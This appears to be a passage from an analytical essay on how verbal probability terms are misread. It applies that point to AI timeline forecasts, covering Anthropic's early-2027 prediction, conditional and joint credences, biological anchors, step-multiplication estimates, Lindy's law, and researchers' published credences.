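The 50% for "could" is less informative than it looks, because when someone marked several neighbouring figures, Wark recorded the average. For an analyst who thought that "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90%, he recorded 50%. Some people who seem to have read "could" as an even chance may have meant that it conveys no particular chance.

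Official definitions help only somewhat. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as one above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study that tested these definitions on the public in 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One group saw the original wording and the IPCC's table of definitions. The other group saw the numbers in the sentences themselves, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)".

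In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of people in the first group understood the terms correctly, compared with 40% in the second. Budescu told them that people may have let their own opinions about the climate affect their answers, even though the researchers asked people not to.

The IPCC's definitions also cause some of the misunderstanding, because its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than everyday usage. When Budescu and his colleagues based new ranges on how Americans use the words, about 40% of British and Australian participants' answers fell within them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. An AI researcher who writes "very unlikely" to mean 3% should therefore expect many readers to imagine a higher number.

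Speakers use "can" for extreme outcomes, but listeners take those outcomes to be probable. In four experiments in *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013), people saw how a product's performance varied and completed sentences about it. When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but that it "can" last 3.5, the longest time in the data. A fifth experiment found that people who read a "can" statement took the outcome to be probable.

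The same person can say that an outcome could happen and that it is likely. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier study in which participants saw a range of sea-level projections and chose 45 centimetres, which occurred in 10% of cases, as a "possible" rise. The same participants later put the chance of that rise at 50%.

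The preference for extremes probably doesn't come from people reading "45 centimetres" as "up to 45 centimetres", which would make a higher figure reasonable. Juanchich and her colleagues tested a similar explanation and found that only a minority read predictions that way, and that those who did gave no higher probabilities. When the researchers let 114 British participants choose their own words, only about 15% of the resulting statements were about extreme outcomes, so the problem seems to come from particular words, including "can" and "possible".

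Whether the outcome is good or bad may also matter. Filkukova and Teigen, in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, found that people thought the side effects a product "can" have were more frequent than its intended benefits. If the same is true of AI, "AI could cause a catastrophe" will sound more probable than "AI could cure this disease", even when the speaker thinks they are equally likely. None of these experiments used statements about AI, so this is a guess.

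Words for low probabilities also affect what people do. Teigen describes an experiment about a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. When participants read that there was "some possibility" it would help, nearly all of them advised her to try it. When they read that it was "quite uncertain" whether the treatment would help, only a third did. Yet people take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30–35%. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

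A larger set of experiments gives a more mixed result. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with "there is a small possibility" in a sample of 481 people. The average estimates were similar, at 24% and 19%. But 97% of those who read "unlikely" explained it with a reason why the event would not happen, against 20% of those who read the other phrase. Those who read "unlikely" were also about twice as likely to think that the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues. The word clearly directed attention to the event not happening, but in another experiment, with 802 people, the wording made no measurable difference to how concerned participants were.

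### "Cannot be ruled out" and other wordings

OpenAI argued in 2018 that near-term AGI could not be ruled out. If this meant only that nobody at the time knew enough to exclude it, later events could not have proved the claim wrong, whether or not AGI arrived. Teigen's review lists "it cannot be ruled out" among phrases too indeterminate to be useful. The phrase does have a use in AI companies' safety rules, where being unable to rule out a danger can trigger precautions, but there it assigns the burden of proof rather than estimating a probability.

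In the abstract of Google DeepMind's 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues make an even weaker claim, that it "cannot be ruled out that AI progress might continue to accelerate" over the next few years. This hedges twice, with "cannot be ruled out" and again with "might". Kent asked analysts not to write this way, because "it may be possible" claims no more than "it is possible" does. The sentence is also about the pace of AI progress in general, so quoting it as a view about whether LLMs will become transformative AI changes both the strength of the claim and its topic.

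The abstract also calls for a worldwide research effort to prepare for this prospect. That recommendation requires acceleration to be too probable to ignore, and this doesn't follow from the fact that it can't be ruled out. The body of the report gives the recommendation more support. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Three more years at that rate would increase effective compute a thousandfold.

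Genewein and colleagues say that AI abilities might rise anywhere between linearly and exponentially as effective compute grows exponentially, and they give no probability for either. They are much more confident that today's AI will get cheaper than that AI will get better, though the abstract doesn't make this clear. They call it "highly plausible" that the work today's models can do will become cheap and widely available, because they expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year.

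Genewein and colleagues say that progress may continue without major blockers until at least the end of the decade, and that it may "equally" run into limits by then. Here "equally" probably just means "also", though even a careful reader could easily take it literally, as giving the two outcomes the same probability, perhaps 50% each. A journalist who reported even odds would probably be turning two statements about what could happen into a claim about how likely it is, which Genewein and colleagues did not make.

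A conditional claim can sound like a forecast too. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting AI development, argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques". They are very confident that building one this way would have that result, but their claim gives no probability that current techniques can produce a superintelligence. Someone who thinks those techniques never will could still accept the claim.

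Priya's credence that an architecture will become transformative AI rises as she defines the architecture more broadly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, however, the broad phrase "anything remotely like" makes the claim bolder. They claim that every system built with a certain kind of technique would be fatal. The more broadly they define that kind, the harder the claim is to defend, because a single safe system within the definition would be a counterexample.

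### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic has given an unusually specific forecast of what it calls powerful AI. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do on a computer, and could run as millions of copies. Anthropic has worded the probability of its forecast differently at different times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, collected several versions in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The last column of the table adds how Wark's analysts interpreted the main verb in each version.

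| Anthropic's words | Where they appear | Most common reading of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| "could come as early as 2026" | Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could": 50%, no consensus |
| "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Submission to the White House, March 2025 | "could": 50%, no consensus |
| "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Blog post about the submission | "expect": 80%, no consensus |
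| "will be built during this Administration" | The same submission | "will": 100%, consensus |

The administration ends in January 2029, so the last row allows about two more years than the others. The first three rows differ mostly in how strong a claim they make. In his essay, Amodei adds that powerful AI could take much longer, so "as early as" gives only the earliest date in a range. The blog post cites that essay for its "we expect", so Anthropic appears to have turned its own statement that powerful AI could arrive early into a statement that it probably will. It may simply have become more confident in the meantime. Jack Clark, one of its founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this forecast.

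Greenblatt assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. He takes "we expect" to suggest more than that and "could" to suggest perhaps 25% or more. His own figure, which he gave in late 2025, is 6%. Kent's scale would call that "almost certainly not", yet Greenblatt says it is high enough to be very concerning. He thinks the forecast will clearly have failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot do any of three things:

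- carry out all or nearly all AI research and development without human help;
- do nearly all of the remote work in research and development at a typical company or laboratory, in most relevant fields;
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

How much a failed prediction would show depends on the probability Anthropic had in mind, which it never gave. Greenblatt puts the chance of failure at 94%. If Anthropic meant a 50% chance of success, failure is 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 times, as probable on his view as on Anthropic's, which would be fairly weak evidence that he understood AI progress better. If Anthropic meant 80%, the ratio would be 4.7. If it meant 25%, the ratio would be only 1.3, and Anthropic could reasonably say that it had learned almost nothing. A success would be stronger evidence in Anthropic's favor, with a ratio of about 8 if it meant 50%.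 A company that says "could" before the date and "we expect" on other occasions can choose afterwards which probability it meant.

Amodei's forecasts about programming have the same problem. In early 2025 he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where" it wrote essentially all of it. People can check the first forecast because it says what is likely, and Greenblatt thinks it was wrong, though he calls the situation somewhat complicated. The second only says what is possible, so it could not have been refuted however much code people were still writing by hand in March 2026.

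Anthropic had published few intermediate forecasts, so Greenblatt wrote some consistent with powerful AI arriving in March 2027. He took *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and shortened its schedule to about 60% of its original length. By March 2026 in the resulting timeline, AI can complete most tasks that take an Anthropic engineer a day. By June it can complete most tasks that take two weeks, by September most that take many months, and by December it can do all research engineering. Greenblatt himself expected AI in December 2026 to be roughly as capable as the timeline has it in March 2026. He based this partly on the trend in METR's task horizons, which pointed to AI completing 16-hour tasks about 50% of the time and 3-hour tasks about 80% of the time by the end of the year. He also thought that breakthroughs large enough to break such trends happen about once a decade.

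The evidence by November 2026 is mixed on Greenblatt's predictions and mostly against Anthropic's forecast. On METR's own tasks, models have improved faster than the trend he used. Claude Mythos Preview, from early in the year, had already reached the 80% horizon that the trend predicted for December. Based on METR's estimate, Anthropic's progress also seems to have sped up more than he expected. He had thought that even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

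But OpenAI's figures for real work show its agents far behind the timeline he wrote for Anthropic. The timeline had AI completing most tasks that take a person many months by September, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. These are a different company's agents, and research tasks may be harder than engineering ones, but the gap is very large. For powerful AI to arrive by early 2027, AI would have to go from failing at most of these research tasks to replacing the researchers within a few months.

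OpenAI has been more careful to separate its plans from its forecasts. When it announced that it was aiming for automated AI research by March 2028, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the target dates "internal goals" and said they might be quite wrong. A goal can be worth setting even with a 20% chance of success, so the announcement does not show how likely OpenAI thinks it is to succeed.

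## How the probabilities fit together

A forecast with a number in it can still mislead people who don't know which probability the number stands for. Let A be the event that AGI arrives by a given date. Let C be the event that the first AGI comes by way of the current paradigm, meaning LLM agents and gradual improvements to them. A researcher can then be unsure about four different things:

- P(A), the probability that AGI of any kind arrives by the date;
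- P(C given A), the probability that it comes by way of the current paradigm, assuming that it arrives by the date;
- P(A and C), the probability that both are true;
- the sufficiency claim, which is that the current architecture would reach transformative AI given enough compute, data and gradual improvement. This claim has no date.

The first AGI either comes by way of the current paradigm or it doesn't, so

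P(A) = P(A and C) + P(A and not C).

The joint credence, P(A and C), is the chance of AGI multiplied by the current paradigm's share of that chance:

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C given A).

### What 65% means

Greenblatt gave a conditional probability of this kind in a 2025 comment on Byrnes's essay *Foom and Doom*. Assuming AGI before 2035, he thought it about 65% likely that LLMs had "basically scaled to AGI" and were the key paradigm. By AGI he meant full automation of AI research and development. He counted reinforcement learning as part of the paradigm, as long as the training started from an LLM. He said he hadn't thought the number through very well, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

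The 65% applies only if AGI arrives before 2035, so forecasting also requires a probability for that. If that probability is 50%, a figure chosen here for illustration and not Greenblatt's own, then the probability that LLMs lead to AGI before 2035 is 65% of 50%, or 32.5%. The remaining 17.5% is the probability that AGI arrives before 2035 some other way.

Someone with these beliefs can truthfully say both that LLMs will probably not lead to AGI before 2035, because they don't in 135 of the 200 futures, and that if AGI comes before 2035, LLMs will probably be what led to it. Quoting only the first statement would make this person sound like an LLM skeptic such as LeCun.

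| P(A), assumed | LLMs bring AGI before 2035 | Something else does | No AGI before 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 7% | 80% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 52% | 28% | 20% |

Every row uses a conditional credence of 65%. At that value, the joint credence that LLMs bring AGI before 2035 is above one half only if P(A) is above 0.5/0.65, or about 77%. Greenblatt has doubts about the 65%, but they matter less here than P(A) does. If P(A) is 50%, raising the conditional credence from 30% to 90% raises the joint credence from 15% to 45%, which is still below one half.

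Two people can also reach the same joint credence from opposite views. One gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2035 and, if it does, a 40% chance of coming from LLMs, for a joint credence of 32%. The other gives AGI only a 35% chance of arriving by then, but a 92% chance of coming from LLMs if it does, because they doubt that anything else could get there so soon. Their joint credence is also about 32%. A survey that asked only for the joint credence would record them as agreeing.

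In the same essay, Byrnes guessed that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think of LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He said they admit, when asked directly, that the algorithms might change in important ways, but answer every other question as if they won't. Greenblatt is at least a partial exception, since he gave only about 30% to superintelligence coming basically from scaling LLMs and said most of his work did not rely on strong assumptions about the paradigm. He didn't make clear whether the 30% also assumed AGI before 2035.

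P(C given A) also depends on the date. One reader told Greenblatt to use 2030 or 2032 instead of 2035, because by then the growth in compute would have to slow and developers would have run out of easily available text. If LLMs had not automated AI research by that point, the reader thought, AI probably needed a new paradigm. On this view, P(C given A) falls as the date gets later. The joint credence cannot fall, because any future in which LLMs bring AGI before 2035 is also one in which they bring it before 2060. For example, if P(A) rose from 50% for 2035 to 80% for 2060 and the joint credence rose from 32.5% to 44%, P(C given A) would drop from 65% to 55%.

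These numbers set a lower limit on a person's credence in the sufficiency claim but don't determine it. If LLMs bring AGI before 2035, and AGI is transformative, then LLMs were sufficient, so someone with a joint credence of 32.5% must give the sufficiency claim at least 32.5%. But LLMs might also be sufficient in many of the futures without AGI before 2035, for example if a war or a law holds developers back or the work takes until 2040. They might also be sufficient in some of the 35 futures where another kind of system gets there first. The same person could therefore give the sufficiency claim 40% or 90% without contradiction.

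### Estimating the compute

One way to get numbers such as P(A) is to estimate how much computing power a transformative model would need and when a developer could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, did this in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that the numbers were "very much in flux". Her work became known as biological anchors and was probably the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra explained that she counted AI as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

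Cotra first asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used the human brain as proof that some amount is enough and considered several ways to estimate the compute it took to produce a brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives her estimates in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 10²³ FLOP.

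| What training the model would be like | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Training a network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| As powerful as a brain, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
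| As powerful as a brain, with feedback after weeks or even decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

"Feedback" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. The effect is clear at once when a model answers true-or-false questions, but might not be clear for years when a model is learning to run a company. Cotra considered this the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

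She then estimated when developers could afford each amount. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Her weighted results gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

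These probabilities are closest to joint credences, with C meaning a single large model trained by improved versions of 2020 methods. The calculation leaves out AI that arrives through a new paradigm, as well as anything, such as regulation, that might stop a developer from training a model they could afford. Cotra therefore thought its probabilities were too high for early dates and too low for late ones, as Epoch AI explains.

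In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her most important reason was that she had lowered the standard for what counts as transformative. She had previously pictured AI that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. Now she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most machine learning research and engineering, because it would soon help build an AI that could do the scientific research. If people alone needed ten years to build that AI scientist, AI that made machine learning research ten times faster would reduce this to one year. Her two medians are therefore partly for different events, so the ten-year difference is a poor measure of how much her expectations about the speed of AI progress had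 changed.

Her new numbers also imply conditional probabilities that she had not stated. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2036, the chance that it would arrive in the next four years would be (0.50 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or 23%. If it had not arrived by 2040, the chance that it would arrive in the next ten years would be (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 20%. One commenter found this drop in the yearly chance surprisingly steep. Cotra replied that the boom in AI spending could not last, and that the yearly chance would fall once spending grew more slowly. She admitted that the numbers would probably shift if she thought about them more.

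### How biological anchors fared

Alexander thinks Cotra got nearly everything right except the date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he relies on John Crox's comparison of her assumptions, and those in Tom Davidson's later version of her model, with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency tripled each year instead. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 they expected.

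An error in a growth rate has a large effect over many years. Suppose transformative AI needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as developers had in 2020. If effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, they would reach that level in log(10¹²)/log(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years, in the early 2040s. If it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, they would reach it in 11.7 years, in the early 2030s. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

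Cotra took her rate mostly from a single paper, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not measure their progress towards it directly. Even without that adjustment, her rate would have been much too low, since halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She had said that she spent the least time on this part of her model.

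Alexander points out that the corrected date of 2030 fits what forecasters now tend to expect. This is fairly weak support for the model, because the rapid progress that changed Crox's inputs also changed the forecasters' expectations, and nobody will know until 2030 whether the date was right.

*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) rejects the method itself, arguing that averaging guesses helps when each is roughly right, but not when they have nothing to do with the answer. Its main example is the evolution estimate, more than 90% of which comes from nematode worms. Alexander replies that the very high and very low estimates cancel out, and that keeping only the estimate for a brain-like network with feedback within hours or days barely changes the forecast. His reply shows that the strange estimates did little damage, but not that the remaining one is reliable.

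The essay also argues that reasoning at run time was the kind of change that Cotra's model could not capture. Earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, so much of the recent progress must have come from something other than more training compute. Alexander considers the change too small to count as a new paradigm, so the dispute is partly about how broadly to define the current one.

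Yudkowsky had objected to the report for another reason. He argued that if the current paradigm would not succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one before then. In the notation above, he was objecting that Cotra had estimated P(A and C) but left out P(A and not C). The omission hasn't mattered much so far, because LLMs improved faster than Cotra expected and no new paradigm has replaced them.

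### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also list everything that must happen before AGI arrives and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they wrote for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. The contest judges' estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the contest's definition of AGI to require AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and that companies have already deployed on a large scale.

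| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
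| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising one | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied conditional probabilities, where each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. This works however strongly the steps are correlated. People will put far more effort into chips and robots if the algorithms have been invented, so success at one step makes success at others more likely. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities would ignore this. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance and always happen together. The chance of both is 50%, but multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the first has happened, the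 second is certain, so multiplying conditional probabilities gives 0.5 × 1, which is the correct 50%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their probabilities are conditional in this way. They assume, for instance, that a world on course for AGI builds chip factories much faster than we do today, but also has a higher risk of war and heavy regulation. The objection therefore doesn't undermine their method, though it may still apply to particular numbers. By the third step, the world already has AI that can learn human jobs faster than people can, and many copies of it could work on cheaper chips and better robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that this would help much with chips, which are approaching physical limits. They estimate that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expect hardware to improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years.

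If someone more optimistic raised the probabilities of the steps for running costs, robots and production to 50%, 90% and 80%, the overall probability would be 3.3%. Also raising each of the first two steps to 80% would bring it to 8.7%, still lower than the most sceptical judge's credence. For ten equally likely steps to give a 50% chance of AGI, each would need a probability of 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

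Whether every step is necessary matters more than whether the steps are correlated. If AGI could arrive without one of them, multiplying their probabilities leaves out every future in which it does. For example, a war might delay AGI by two years and still let it arrive by 2043. Cotra decided in 2022 that the first transformative models probably would not need to learn new skills efficiently, which would remove the second step. Robots are necessary for AI that does nearly all valuable work, but not for every kind of transformative AI on Karnofsky's definition. The 0.4% is the estimated probability of one very demanding event, so it shouldn't be quoted as the chance of transformative AI.

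A list of steps can also miss how success at one step makes up for failure at another. A hiker who averages 20 miles a day has about an even chance of covering 100 miles in five days, but only a 1 in 32 chance of walking at least 20 miles every day. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some of this. Their probability for running costs accounts for a wide range of computing needs, and they note that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed few chips.

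None of the ten steps is specific to LLMs. The 60% for algorithms covers anything people might invent by 2043, so the result estimates P(A) but not how much of that probability comes from the current paradigm.

### Waiting for the next paradigm

Alexander estimates the waiting time for a new paradigm with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Transformers appeared nine years ago, so he expects to wait another nine years for a discovery of similar importance. Modern deep learning is 16 years old, so he expects a discovery on that scale to take another 16. He also gives each a 25% chance of arriving sooner, within three and five years respectively. Alexander doesn't give a formula, but the usual version of the law produces these figures.

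Suppose a paradigm has already lasted for a years and will last for another t. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in its lifetime, then the fraction of the lifetime already over, a/(a + t), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait is shorter than x years when this fraction is larger than a/(a + x). The probability of that is

1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x).

Setting this to 1/2 gives x = a, which is why Alexander expects another nine years after nine have passed. Setting it to 1/4 gives x = a/3, or three years for a discovery like the transformer and 5.3 years for one like deep learning. The distribution also has a long tail, with a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized discovery takes more than 27 years.

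The exact formula has little effect on these figures. If big discoveries instead arrived at a constant average rate, with the same median wait of nine years, the chance of another one would reach 25% after 3.7 years. The choice of which discovery the next one has to match matters much more. Alexander's tree dates networks with several layers to 1967, and using that date would give a 25% chance within about 20 years. He could equally have started from reasoning models in 2024, which would give a 25% chance within eight months.

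Alexander notes that people who expect LLMs to reach AGI think it will take about three to five years. But he is comparing their expectations for AGI itself with a 25% chance of finding a new paradigm. Someone would still have to make the new design work at a large scale, and it might then need another discovery. On the delay, Alexander argues that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly on building up computing power, which AI companies now have. His argument doesn't address the possibility that the new paradigm also falls short.

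A rough calculation can include both. Suppose a new paradigm would take three years to develop into AGI. To produce AGI before 2035, it would have to appear by the end of 2031, about five years from now. The formula gives a 5/(9 + 5), or 36%, chance of a discovery like the transformer in that time. In the example based on Greenblatt's 65%, the chance that something other than the current paradigm brings AGI before 2035 was 17.5%. The two figures are consistent if the next discovery of this size has a roughly even chance of being enough for AGI and leading to it before LLMs do. Someone who thinks even odds are much too optimistic should give LLMs more than 65% of the chance of AGI before 2035, even if they have a low opinion of LLMs.

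Alexander believes the wait could be even shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown extremely fast and AI will soon contribute to the research. But he also expects companies to avoid risky new paradigms as long as LLMs keep improving with scale. If he is right, the serious search for a new paradigm may not begin until LLMs stop improving. He thinks companies would then need only a few months to try the proposals they already have. The wait would be that short only if one of those proposals works, and Lindy's law gives no reason to think one will.

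### If the current paradigm stalls

The AI Futures Model comes from the group that published *AI 2027*, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It starts from the growth in METR's task horizon and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for AI to take over the coding at an AI company. It then calculates how much automated coding and research would speed up further progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the group guesses that AI will start to improve itself in earnest when the horizon reaches between a few weeks and a few months, though the figure on METR's own tasks could be quite different.

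In a model of this kind, progress slows when its inputs do, for example if companies can no longer increase their spending so quickly. It is harder to represent a limit that LLMs cannot pass however much compute they have, because a trend gives no sign of such a limit until progress begins to slow. A forecaster can allow for one by changing the model's settings, for instance by requiring a much longer horizon, or by adjusting the result afterwards:

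P(A) = P(no stall) × P(A given no stall) + P(stall) × P(A given a stall).

Suppose a trend model that doesn't allow for a stall puts the chance of AGI by 2034 at 50%. A forecaster who thinks there is a 25% chance that LLMs stall and that nothing replaces them for decades should lower this to 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%. Her median date becomes the year by which the model puts the chance at 67%, since 0.75 × 0.67 is about 0.5. If she agrees with Alexander that companies would find a replacement within months, she hardly needs to change the model's date. If she puts the chance of a permanent stall above 50%, then however fast the horizon is growing now, her probability of AGI never reaches 50% and she has no median date.

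## Credences that individual researchers have stated

Most of the estimates that AI researchers have published are for AGI or automated AI research arriving by any route, and few are specific to the current architecture. The last column of the table shows whether each estimate covers any kind of system or only the current paradigm.

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI research parity is the point at which such a company would lose less by firing all its programmers and researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

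| Who and when | Event | Number | Condition | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, February 2025 | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% within four years, 50% within eight | None stated | Any |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | LLMs are the key paradigm behind full automation | 65% | Full automation before 2035 | Current paradigm |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | About 26% by the end of 2028 | Mostly ignores strong policies to slow AI | Any |
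| Greenblatt, April 2026 | AI research parity | Median early 2031 | Same as above | Any |
| Ajeya Cotra, by April 2026 | AI research parity | Median early 2030 | None reported | Any |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | None reported | Any |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Median end of 2028 | None stated | Any |
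| Eli Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, 90% by 2085 | None stated | Any |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | None stated | Any |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Any |
| Thane Ruthenis, undated | LLMs can become AGI | 15% | None, and no date | Current paradigm |

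Greenblatt's 65% is conditional, unlike Ruthenis's 15%, so the two can be compared only roughly, using Greenblatt's other numbers. In February 2025 he gave full automation a 50% chance by early 2033, so his credence for 2035 should have been at least 50%. If he held both views at once, multiplying 50% by 65% puts his credence that LLMs are sufficient at about a third or more, over twice Ruthenis's.

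A probability that covers any route to transformative AI is also more informative about the current paradigm when its date is close. On Alexander's version of Lindy's law, the chance of a discovery like the transformer between April 2026 and the end of 2028 was about 2.7/(9 + 2.7), or 23%, and turning it into an automated researcher would take more time. Most of Greenblatt's 26% therefore presumably covers LLMs and gradual improvements to them. The same inference doesn't work for a forecast that runs to 2085.

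### Greenblatt on automated research

In February 2025, Greenblatt was forecasting AI that could do everything needed to run an AI company, including making the business decisions. By the start of 2026 he had become more doubtful, and gave full automation about a 15% chance by the end of 2028. He raised this to "a bit below 30%" in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). A footnote gives separate figures of 30% for research parity and perhaps 26% for full automation, meaning that firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%.

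He changed his mind mainly because of AI's performance at programming. Several models in a row had done better than he expected. In his own tests, he gave AI agents, coordinated by software he had written, two programming projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they came close to matching or beating a commercial program in some respects, though with bugs and missing features.

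Agents can work for this long because checking the results is easy and takes few resources. An agent writes a set of tests, runs the program, fixes whatever fails and repeats, so a bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project. For tasks of this kind that need no new ideas, Greenblatt put the 50% time horizon in March 2026 at between a month and several years. That is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected about four times.

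His test on AI research went much less well. He asked the agents to improve something that people had already optimized, and they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding and choosing between ideas, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thinks that AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks, and that little of today's AI research both takes few resources to check and requires no new ideas. He expects that, at the current rate, AI will need at least several more years to match the judgement of the best researchers.

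He still raised his probability, partly because progress had generally been faster than he expected. He also thought that much AI progress comes from fairly uninspired work, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed it up a lot. He expected much larger training runs in 2026, and horizons on easily checked tasks seemed to be growing faster than exponentially, as they should if an agent eventually becomes able to notice and repair any of its mistakes.

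This evidence supports faster AI research better than it supports full automation, which also requires the judgement that his agents lacked. OpenAI's figures from the autumn fit that distinction, since its agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours. But Greenblatt himself gives the best reason for caution about the 26%. He calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they change when he thinks about them more. In the week before publishing, he moved his dates moderately later just by thinking about them.

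### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their forecasts for longer than almost anyone and have kept a record of them. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
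|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

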